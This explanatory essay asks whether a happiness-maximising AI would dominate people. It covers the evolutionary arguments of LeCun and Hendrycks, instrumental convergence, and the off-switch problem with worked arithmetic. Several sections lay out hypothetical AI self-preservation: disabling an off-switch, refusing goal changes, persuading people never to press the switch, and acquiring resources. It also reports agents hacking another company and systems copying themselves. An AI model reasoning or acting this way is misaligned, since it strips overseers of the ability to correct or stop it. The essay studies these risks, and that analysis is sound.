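# Would an AI that maximises human happiness dominate people?

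## What does it mean for a machine to oppress, dominate or exploit people?

A happiness maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal (what it pursues for its own sake) is as much human happiness as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use the idea to ask whether people could live safely beside a machine that was far more capable than they are and aimed to benefit them, and in particular whether it would end up ruling them.

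The optimistic answer is that a machine whose only goal is human happiness has no motive to oppress anyone. People oppress and exploit one another to gain money, labour, status or safety from rivals, and the machine would not want any of these for itself. Exploiting people would also work against its goal, because exploited people tend to be unhappy.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) applies a version of the argument to existing AI systems. He traces the urge to dominate to natural selection, which made living things compete for resources. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness instead, which Heylighen concludes makes the systems "the opposite of selfish, dominant, or competitive". He is writing about language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act, and he holds that these have no goals of their own. A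 happiness maximiser does have a goal, and pursues it without limit, so applying the argument to it needs separate support.

### Goals and utility functions

A machine can have a goal without the feelings that the word "want" suggests. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions barely fits this definition. It fits much better once software turns it into an agent. A user then states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

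Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Suppose a machine looks after a town, and only three outcomes are possible. Everyone is miserable (utility 0), everyone is content (0.6), or everyone is delighted (1). The machine can follow a cautious policy that is certain to leave people content, which has an expected utility of 0.6. Or it can follow a bold policy with a 70% chance of delight and a 30% chance of misery. To get the expected utility of the bold policy, multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add:

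0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Optimising here means choosing the option with the highest expected utility, so the machine gambles. If contentment had scored 0.8, the machine would have chosen the safe option. The example has three outcomes because the utilities of two would show only which one is better, while the utility of a middle outcome shows how much risk the machine will take to improve on it. Tarsney's framework assumes a finite set of at least three outcomes, with utilities between 0 and 1.

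The machine's utility function scores how happy people are, regardless of who runs the town. If the machine could delight everyone either by advising the council or by replacing it, the result would score 1 either way, and the machine would choose whichever method was more likely to work. Self-government counts only so far as it affects people's happiness. A designer could write a utility function that gave self-government some weight of its own, but the machine would then no longer be a pure happiness maximiser.

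Tarsney grants that expected-utility maximisation is a substantive assumption about how an agent reasons. Heylighen goes further and doubts that anyone could write down a realistic utility function, because real decisions depend on more interacting variables than any computer could evaluate. If that is right, a perfect happiness maximiser is impossible, and the practical question is how a rough approximation would behave.

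A utility function captures an agent's final goals. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps with some further goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the example of filing a tax return to warn against thinking of instrumental goals as urges. Nobody has a drive to file taxes, yet many people with very different aims do it every year. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival for itself, whereas a machine might value survival only for the work it could still do.

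According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and doesn't imply wisdom or decency. A highly intelligent machine could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

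Optimists can take some comfort from the thesis. If it holds, a superintelligent happiness maximiser is possible, and intelligence does not automatically bring a desire to dominate. But intelligence does not automatically bring kindness either, so any benevolence has to come from how people build and train the machine. Heylighen rejects the thesis for language models, arguing that they pick up human values from the same human text that makes them intelligent.

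### Three different wrongs

People often use "oppress", "dominate" and "exploit" interchangeably, but the differences matter here because the optimistic argument is much stronger for some of these wrongs than for others.

Oppression is the actual, lasting and unjust restriction of people's lives by those with power over them. A standard case is the treatment of Black South Africans under apartheid, which Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, uses to illustrate the word's traditional meaning, tyranny by a ruling group. Young also describes a wider, structural meaning, on which the ordinary habits and institutions of a well-intentioned society can oppress people without any tyrant. Even someone who prefers the narrower meaning can learn from the wider one that an oppressor need not be malicious.

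In the republican theory of freedom, domination is having unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives, whether or not one uses it. The usual example is a slaveholder who is too lazy or too kind to give orders. The enslaved person is left alone, but only as long as the slaveholder's mood lasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), some philosophers object that this definition is too broad, since every nurse could harm a patient. They would reserve the word for power that someone actually abuses.

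To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them for one's own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off for buying it, since the alternative is death. The sale is exploitative because the seller uses the hiker's desperation to take far more than a fair share of the gain.

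Oppression, domination and exploitation can each occur without the others. The water seller exploits the hiker only once, which is hardly lasting oppression. A society may oppress its unemployed by denying them opportunities they have a right to, but this isn't exploitation if nobody gains from their idleness.

The most useful case for thinking about machines is a kind guardian who controls an orphan's money, schooling and medical care, answers to no court, and spends every penny on the child's good. The guardian does not exploit the child, because the guardian takes nothing. Yet the guardian could do anything to the child, and no one could prevent it. Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican, accepts the consequence that caring parents who are not subject to any law dominate their children just as uncaring ones do. Other republicans soften this a little by pointing out that laws against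 abuse reduce domination, because a guardian who is still physically able to do harm can no longer do it with impunity.

The charge of exploitation mostly does not apply to an AI that maximises human happiness, because an exploiter must benefit and this machine has no interests apart from ours. Oppression is harder to dismiss, because an oppressor need not gain anything. If the machine worked a few people to exhaustion for everyone else's pleasure, those few would have a serious complaint, and they may be better described as oppressed than exploited. Domination does not even require the machine to do anything. If it could override everyone and no one could stop it, it would dominate people from the day it gained that power, however gently it behaved afterwards.

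### Which happiness, and how would a machine measure it?

An AI that maximises human happiness could have at least three different aims, depending on what "happiness" means. The word can mean pleasure, the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. It can mean life satisfaction, a favourable judgement of one's life as a whole. It can also mean getting what one wants, though philosophers usually treat this as a theory of wellbeing (what makes a life go well for the person living it) rather than a state of mind.

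Pleasure and life satisfaction often go together, but they don't have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes an artist who suffers a great deal but cares little about suffering and wholeheartedly affirms her life. She is satisfied without much pleasure. It also describes a cancer patient who comes to prize gratitude and fortitude after the diagnosis, and so becomes more satisfied with life while believing it is going worse than before.

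The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) summarises Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, in which people can have pleasure without getting what they want. The machine can simulate any experience perfectly, and users never learn that they are in a simulation. Someone who wants to climb Everest would feel every sensation of the climb without having climbed it. Most people dislike the idea of plugging in, and the main reason they give is that they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Some evidence also suggests that different senses of happiness diverge in ordinary life, with a high income raising people's satisfaction with their lives more than their moment-to-moment mood.

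Whichever sense of happiness the designers chose, the machine would have to measure it. Since no instrument can measure happiness directly, the machine would need a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, such as smiles, ratings or survey answers. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky mentions an early proposal to train AIs to recognise pictures of smiling faces and treat those pictures as rewards, in the hope that the mature system would value happiness itself.

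Surveys are a more sophisticated measure of happiness than smiles, but they are still proxies. Some research suggests that people asked how satisfied they are with their lives make up an answer on the spot, and that the weather or finding a dime can change it, though psychologists still disagree about how much this matters. People in one country may also report more satisfaction than people in another simply because they expect less. A proxy can therefore improve while what it stands for stays the same, much as a school can raise its test scores by drilling pupils for the test.

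### Three routes to rule

A machine might come to rule people for three different reasons. It might seek power for its own sake, it might need power to achieve another goal, or it might rule people as a way of doing them good.

A machine with power among its final goals would seek it for its own sake, as some would-be emperors seem to have done. Machines in science fiction are usually like this. Evolution is one possible source of such a goal. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, suggests that training could accidentally be another. Developers reward systems for completing tasks reliably, and because many tasks involve gaining power, developers also end up rewarding that. Turner sees a "decent chance" that the system goes on seeking power when it no longer serves a task, and so ends up seeking it for its own sake.

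A machine can also take power as a means to its goal, without valuing power itself. Suppose the town's council plans to switch off the happiness maximiser, and the machine predicts that people will be less happy without it. Stopping the council would then serve its goal, even if the machine had no ambition or resentment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about a system that runs a supply chain, for which keeping options open and acquiring resources could be effective strategies. The claim that some instrumental goals serve almost any final goal is called instrumental convergence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that how far this claim applies to a particular machine depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

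Finally, the machine might rule because it judges that people are happier when it decides for them. It might notice that they choose bad jobs, bad diets and bad spouses, and start making these choices itself. This is not sharply distinct from taking power as a means. But in the dispute with the council, the machine takes power to remove an obstacle, and could in principle leave people alone once the threat had passed. Here it acts like the kind guardian, except that its wards never come of age. It helps people by running their lives, so it has no reason to stop as long as this works.

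The optimistic argument directly addresses the wish for power for its own sake. If a happiness maximiser has only one final goal, power is not among its final goals, and the remaining question is whether builders could produce such a machine without Turner's kind of accident. The other two routes need separate arguments. Power could still be useful to a machine that does not desire it for its own sake. And a machine that rules people for their own good does so to make them happy, so its good intentions cannot show that it would leave them free.

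## Is the wish to dominate a product of evolution rather than of intelligence?

Yann LeCun has argued for years that the wish to dominate is a product of evolution rather than of intelligence. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and was chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook. He described the will to dominate as "a very human one (and only for certain humans)" in a Quora question-and-answer session, reported in City AM's *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. He thinks people expect it in machines because they have only ever dealt with human intelligence.

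LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the full argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. Like Bostrom, they hold that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. People are used to seeing intelligence and ambition together because, among our primate ancestors, clever individuals won status and left more offspring. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. AI systems never went through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct, they argue, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

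Zador and LeCun use animal examples to argue that intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, and they live in close, cooperative groups without a clear ranking. The males have looser social ties and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate, but nobody attributes their fighting to greater intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone explains dominance better than intelligence does. This is probably too simple, since female spotted hyenas and female bonobos regularly outrank males with more testosterone, but the argument about intelligence does not depend on the claim about testosterone.

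LeCun also uses people as evidence. In *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, Perrigo quotes him calling it "completely false" that a system wants control because it is intelligent, and saying that the smartest people do not want to dominate the rest. In a social media post, he compared future AI to a politician's staff, many of whom are smarter than their boss and most of whom do not want the boss's job.

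The comparison shows that great ability can go with little ambition, but it is less reassuring about who ends up with power. A private secretary who decides which papers reach the minister has considerable influence over the country without wanting to be minister. The minister can sack a secretary who goes too far, but it might not be possible to remove a machine that does the same.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that people combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive, and that intelligence doesn't require those goals. Half in jest, he offers women as an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. This overstates the contrast, since plenty of women have sought power and some have used it ruthlessly. But men and women are about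 equally intelligent on average, and men commit most of the world's violence, so even a difference of degree supports his argument.

LeCun has not softened his view. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In one incident that July, OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun blamed the people who had built leaky sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain the agents) and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, the agents had no will to dominate anyone, but that is less reassuring than it first seems, because an agent can break into systems without permission just by doing its task.

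Later that month, in Seoul, LeCun made a different argument. He dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule. These claims are about what machines can do and how fast they will improve, not about what a more capable machine would want, which was the subject of his older argument.

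### From staying alive to the pecking order

Zador and LeCun largely assume that evolution produces a drive to dominate. Heylighen tries to show how it does so, starting from what it takes to stay alive.

A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself out of food, water and energy, and it dies if the process stops. Heylighen uses the biological term autopoiesis, or self-production, for this. Unlike a river that is running dry, a thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water. Natural selection eliminated the organisms that failed to look after themselves, and the survivors inherited internal warning systems that correct some mistakes before they become fatal. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry.

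Organisms compete because resources are limited. An organism does better if it gets food and mates and keeps others away from them, so selection tends to favour selfishness. In animals that live in groups, this competition leads to a dominance hierarchy, in which the strongest eats first. Heylighen sees the same instinct in the human pursuit of wealth and status, and in the coups and poisonings of would-be Roman emperors.

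A language model has no such history. Technicians keep the electricity running, and Heylighen says that if the supply failed, the system would stop and do nothing to restore it. Training speeds up the selection for usefulness by strengthening the responses that people approve of, and it produces systems that are submissive, even sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user).

The stronger half of this argument is the negative one, that there is no reason to expect a computer program to acquire an instinct for rank the way organisms did. Each step from metabolism to the pecking order depends on some need that organisms have and programs lack.

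The inference from usefulness to submission is weaker. Selection for usefulness favours whatever the selectors find useful, which only sometimes includes docility. A company that buys an AI to run its deliveries wants the parcels to arrive, and it may well prefer a system that finds a way past obstacles to one that keeps asking permission. Usefulness to one person can also come at the expense of another. An AI that negotiates rents for a landlord could submit completely to the landlord while treating the tenants harshly.

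### What dominance is for

Biologists mean something narrower by dominance than philosophers mean by domination. One animal is dominant over another if it regularly wins their contests, or if the other gives way without a fight. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the classic case, the pecking order, in the 1920s after watching which hens pecked which others at the feeding trough.

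Once a ranking is settled, the weaker hen avoids a fight it would lose, and the stronger one eats without having to fight. High rank also tends to bring food and mates, so where a few animals can monopolise these, selection favours the ones that strive for rank. Paper wasps have dominance hierarchies too, despite their tiny brains, so ambition doesn't require much intelligence. The female elephants suggest that an animal can also be quite intelligent and have very little ambition.

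The great apes are a closer test, because they are all clever but live in very different ways. Male chimpanzees compete hard for rank, and the top male usually fathers more than his share of the young. They also patrol the edges of their territory and sometimes kill males from neighbouring groups. Bonobos are the chimpanzees' closest relatives and have brains of a similar size, but their females form alliances and often outrank males, and lethal attacks seem to be very rare.

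One common explanation is that bonobos evolved where food was more plentiful, which allowed females to stay together and support one another. Biologists still debate this explanation, which attributes the difference to the apes' circumstances rather than their intelligence. Bonobos have ambition too. Males quarrel often, and a male with a high-ranking mother tends to father more offspring.

Orangutans support LeCun's argument less well than he has sometimes suggested. In the same post about politicians' staff, he wrote that orangutans have no drive to dominate because they are not a social species. But big males warn off rivals with long calls and fight them over females, as Zador and LeCun partly acknowledge. Living alone removes the pecking order but leaves much of the rivalry it regulates.

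The apes also show how intelligence helps an animal that wants rank. A male chimpanzee can reach the top without being the strongest in his group. He can groom allies, wait for a rival to weaken, and back a challenger in return for later favours. The primatologist Frans de Waal watched males do this at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands in the 1970s. The comparison with horns is right about motives, but intelligence is much more versatile. It helps an animal find new ways to get power, and it would do the same for a machine that had a reason to seek power.

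Many small, mobile bands of human foragers have no chief, and the men in them share meat and make decisions by discussion. Using ethnographic accounts of many such societies, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that the wish to dominate is older than farming and kings, and that these bands stay equal because their members work to restrain it. They mock a man who boasts and ignore one who gives orders. If he persists, they may leave him behind, and in extreme cases they kill him.

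Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group's ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari greeted a large kill by complaining that it was scrawny, so that the hunter would not think too well of himself. They would hardly have needed this custom if nobody had been inclined to dominate the others.

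Recent foragers are an imperfect guide to the distant past, and some lived in very unequal societies. On the Pacific coast of North America, foragers who could catch and store huge amounts of salmon had hereditary nobles and slaves. This fits the evolutionary account fairly well, because stored fish is a resource that a few people can control.

Boehm's evidence therefore supports LeCun's claim that the will to dominate is part of human nature and is strongest in certain people. It gives less support to the conclusion that people would be safe beside a machine without that will. Foragers stayed free because several of them together could always overpower one, however ambitious he was. A group of people could not overpower a machine far more capable than all of them, so even a machine with no ambition would be in the position of the kind guardian.

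### Could selection breed the drive into AI?

The argument so far assumes that AI systems have not undergone natural selection and will not. Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, disputes this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection can occur without DNA. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it needs variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and different rates of spread for different variants. Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all of these conditions. They differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new versions out of old ones, and companies copy the versions that succeed.

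Hendrycks expects natural selection to favour selfish AI agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads them at the expense of others. This definition doesn't require selfish feelings. A male lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more offspring because the cubs' mother becomes ready to mate sooner, though he understands nothing about genetics. Hendrycks even says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly in this sense. Such a broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach, and an agent could meet it without any wish to dominate. But he also predicts that successful agents will deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

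His reason is competition. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. It will therefore tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Managers will also hand over more decisions as the systems prove reliable, because checking every decision costs money and their rivals have stopped doing it.

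A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose half of all AI agents are scrupulous and half unscrupulous, and that for every copy companies make of a scrupulous agent, they make 1.1 copies of an unscrupulous one. After n rounds of copying, the unscrupulous share is

1.1ⁿ / (1 + 1.1ⁿ)

which comes to about 72% after 10 rounds and 99% after 50. The numbers are invented, but they show why Hendrycks worries about the speed of AI development. What matters is the number of generations, and AI systems can go through generations far faster than animals do.

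The same arithmetic shows that selection can also favour scrupulous agents. If customers and regulators dislike unscrupulous agents, so that companies make only 0.9 copies of them for every copy of a scrupulous one, the unscrupulous agents' share falls to about 26% after 10 rounds and under 1% after 50. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they establish that selection will happen but not what it will favour.

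In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient as a result. Selfishness is the usual outcome of blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

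AI development differs from wild evolution in other ways too. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from rival companies, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps and most animals inherit only from their parents. But for Boudry and Friederich the most important difference is that people decide which AI systems to keep. They define a population as domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and by that definition AI is still domesticated. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed an AI to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

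Hendrycks answers that people who compete hard enough lose control of what they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition made flying safer, because passengers refused to fly with dangerous airlines. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and helped to bankrupt it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its designers understand it poorly. But they deny that this makes selection blind, and note that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

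The farming example also shows that control over which systems survive does not guarantee control over all their traits. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that potato breeding sometimes produced poisonous plants by reactivating a dormant gene. The breeders fully controlled reproduction, and nobody had selected for poison.

In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. They think the analogy with farm animals is too comforting even in breeder scenarios. People breed cattle for milk, and better milk does not make a cow harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control cattle.

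In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control. He argues that a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program is a weak test because, as he and Friederich said in their earlier paper, it has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They expected developers to build systems that have one. His list of possible sources also looks too short. Training might instil a desire for power by accident, as Turner suggests, and a system might pick one up from human writing. Boudry himself cites human writing to explain why language models sometimes produce deceptive text.

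In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests may easily miss a rare, catastrophic failure. This seems right, and it is a good reason for caution about any highly capable system. It is weaker evidence for an evolved drive to dominate, because such a failure could just as well come from a mistake.

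Both sides agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power, selection would favour those that fought to survive. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. Some evidence comes from Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone designing them. Efforts to wipe out feral systems could also make them hardier, much as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria.

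They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving slowly towards it, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves to produce new agents. Boudry answers that people still set the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. He is also less worried about the danger, and expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs fighting feral ones. In their reply, Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They admit that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it could let evolution begin.

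Boudry and Friederich make the stronger case on the narrow question of whether ordinary commercial competition is already breeding a drive to dominate. Hendrycks shows that such selection is possible, but its direction depends on what buyers, governments and armies reward, and he cannot derive that from Lewontin's conditions. His argument does expose a gap in the case for a happiness maximiser, though. Even if one laboratory built a machine that cared only about human happiness, that machine would have to share the world with others, and the kindest machines would not necessarily be the ones that spread.

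Power could also pass to machines that have no drive to seek it. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, doubts that AI development resembles natural selection closely enough to support Hendrycks's argument, since it mostly lacks large populations, mortality and a steady supply of new variation. He also thinks people are projecting human psychology when they picture machines as ambitious. But he points out that companies already protect their AI systems from attack, improve them, and acquire more computing power and energy for them, as an ambitious machine would do for itself. The companies do this for their own reasons, and Estep expects more and more control over decisions to move to the machines as a result.

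### What the missing drive leaves open

The evolutionary argument shows that intelligence alone does not produce an inborn drive to dominate. Animals with tiny brains compete for rank, some highly intelligent ones rarely do, and the differences seem to depend on how each species gets food and mates. A machine would need some other source for such a drive, and anyone who predicts one needs to explain where it would come from.

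The argument does not rule out that a machine with no desire to dominate could take power as a means to some other goal. Boudry and Friederich say their paper does not cover this possibility. LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell debated it in 2019, and neither position depended on the machine enjoying power.

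## Would a machine that does not want power still have reason to take it?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine would have reason to take power even if it did not want power for its own sake. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If it were powerful enough, he argued, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not win games while switched off. It would also break into other computers to copy itself and steal what it needed, because more computing power would help it win more games. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless designers deliberately counteract them, even in a machine that did not evolve.

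Bostrom turned the idea into the general thesis of instrumental convergence, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals because those goals help with so many final goals. Tarsney points out that people could then predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing anything about its final goals.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if staying in operation would help most agents, it takes substantial extra assumptions to show that they are likely to avoid shutdown. A law degree would help most people with something, yet most never get one because it takes years and costs a lot. Whether a machine would seek power likewise depends on the downsides of doing so and on what else it could do.

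### Why a kind goal is no exemption

The happiness maximiser in the town had a reason to resist the council's plan to switch it off only because it expected people to be less happy without it. If engineers offered to replace it with a machine that would make people even happier, the maximiser would have a reason to help them switch it off. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself, so a machine need not preserve any particular body as long as something carries on its work.

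The machine also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers as well. The robot resists because the change would lead it to play less chess. The town's engineers might decide to make their machine value self-government for its own sake. The machine would judge this change by its present goal. It would predict that the new version would sometimes accept a less happy town to respect a vote, so it would have a reason to refuse even if the new goal were better.

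Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal because nobody would otherwise trust it enough to make a deal.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler go further in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), and deny that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the means that its goal requires, and that an agent that has dropped the goal isn't failing in this way. They seem right that losing a goal is not in itself irrational. But the town's machine still has its old goal when it decides whether to let the engineers change it. If it cares how happy people will be next year, and expects the change to make them less happy, it has a reason to refuse.

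Greater intelligence helps with most goals too. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, Omohundro says that a better algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, and that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. Bostrom is more cautious, because intelligence has drawbacks and an agent with access to good advice may need little of its own. The young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain. A happiness maximiser is unlikely to reach the point of needing less intelligence, because human happiness is a very hard subject.

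Finally, the town's machine could use more money for clinics and more electricity for its own calculations. Even a machine with a modest goal can have reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom describes an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as it has no better use for them. He accepts that further resources may not be worth pursuing if they take too much effort to get or if rivals are strong.

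Omohundro lists the ways of taking resources from others as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A kind goal discourages the cruel ways much more than the gentle ones. The chess robot's utility function includes no penalty for murder, but a happiness maximiser that murdered people would greatly reduce the happiness it is trying to maximise. Theft would reduce it too. But manipulation that nobody notices might not reduce happiness at all, and neither might domination, if people were comfortable under it.

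### The price of a cup of coffee

In his lecture slides, Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that must fetch coffee. The robot reasons that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it must disable its off-switch. We can use arithmetic to work out when this conclusion follows.

Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let there be a 0.01 chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is

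0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

If the machine disables the switch, it is certain to deliver the coffee and gets 1. Disabling the switch gains only 0.01, but an optimiser will do it if it has no reason not to.

The designers can give the robot a reason not to disable the switch by subtracting 0.05 from its utility if it does. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which is less than the 0.99 it gets by leaving the switch alone.

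Now give the same switch and the same penalty to a machine whose goal is worth 1,000,000 units of happiness. Leaving the switch alone is worth 990,000, and disabling it is worth 999,999.95. The machine gains 10,000 by making sure that nobody can stop it, and a penalty of 0.05 is far too small to matter. If V is the value of the goal, p the chance that someone uses the switch, and c the penalty, the machine disables the switch whenever

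p × V > c

The danger comes from the size of the penalty relative to the goal. Multiplying every utility by 1,000,000, penalty included, would change none of the agent's choices. Here only the goal's value grew, so the penalty fell from 5% of the value of the coffee to one twenty-millionth of the value of the happiness. A designer who knew the stakes could restore the original balance by raising the penalty to 50,000. But the stakes of an open-ended goal grow as the machine finds more people to help, and a penalty large enough for a town may be much too small for a country.

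The chance of a switch-off matters just as much. If the owner has more or less decided to stop the coffee robot, so that p is 0.5, the robot gains 0.5 by disabling the switch, ten times the penalty. The penalty therefore deters the robot least when people most want to switch it off. A huge penalty would stop the robot from disabling the switch, but the robot might instead persuade people never to press it, which the penalty doesn't cover. Some researchers therefore look for designs that give a machine its own reason to accept being switched off.

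### LeCun and Russell's debate

LeCun has long thought such worries far-fetched. In 2016 he wrote that taking over the world would require an AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that the concern was about instrumental goals that happen to harm people, and that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence.

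In 2019 LeCun argued about this with Russell and others on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described the coffee robot as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The robot has a button that switches off the human who might switch it off. Its best policy is to press the button, although it has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

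LeCun replied mainly with engineering arguments. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more. If the safeguards failed, he argued, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack. People could also build a second AI solely to neutralise it, which he said would win because specialised machines always beat general ones. He added that once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would have no further reason to protect itself.

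The point about delivered coffee is correct, but a happiness maximiser never finishes its work. The claim about specialised machines is doubtful, because they win at narrow tasks and stopping an opponent that can try anything is not one. LeCun's case for safeguards is better, and Omohundro partly shares it, since he too recommends adding "prosocial" terms to a machine's utility function, backed by laws. The coffee arithmetic shows that such terms can work, but that they can be useless if they are the wrong size.

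Zador questioned whether killing a human would be the best solution. He argued that a robot that wasn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, and that an all-powerful one could protect itself in many other ways, such as putting a force field around its switch. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a correct but unnatural answer. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in his model as defined, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

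Zador gives a good reason to expect less violence, but his force field would still leave the robot beyond anyone's control. His point about retaliation is stronger than Russell allowed, because the loss from retaliation, unlike a fixed penalty, grows with what the robot has at stake. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch fails with probability q, and that people then shut the robot down for certain. The attempt is worth (1 − q) × V, and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99 × V, so the robot makes the attempt only if q is below 0.01. Because V cancels out, the threat of retaliation deters a machine with a million units of happiness at stake just as well as one fetching coffee. But the threat works only while people can catch and stop the machine, and q falls as the machine becomes more capable.

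LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and again cited orangutans, which are poor evidence given how the males fight. The claim fits people better, since many smokers want a long life but do not quit. But the machine in the coffee example would not neglect the means to its goal in this way. Its instrumental goal is exactly as strong as p × V, which may be trivial or enormous.

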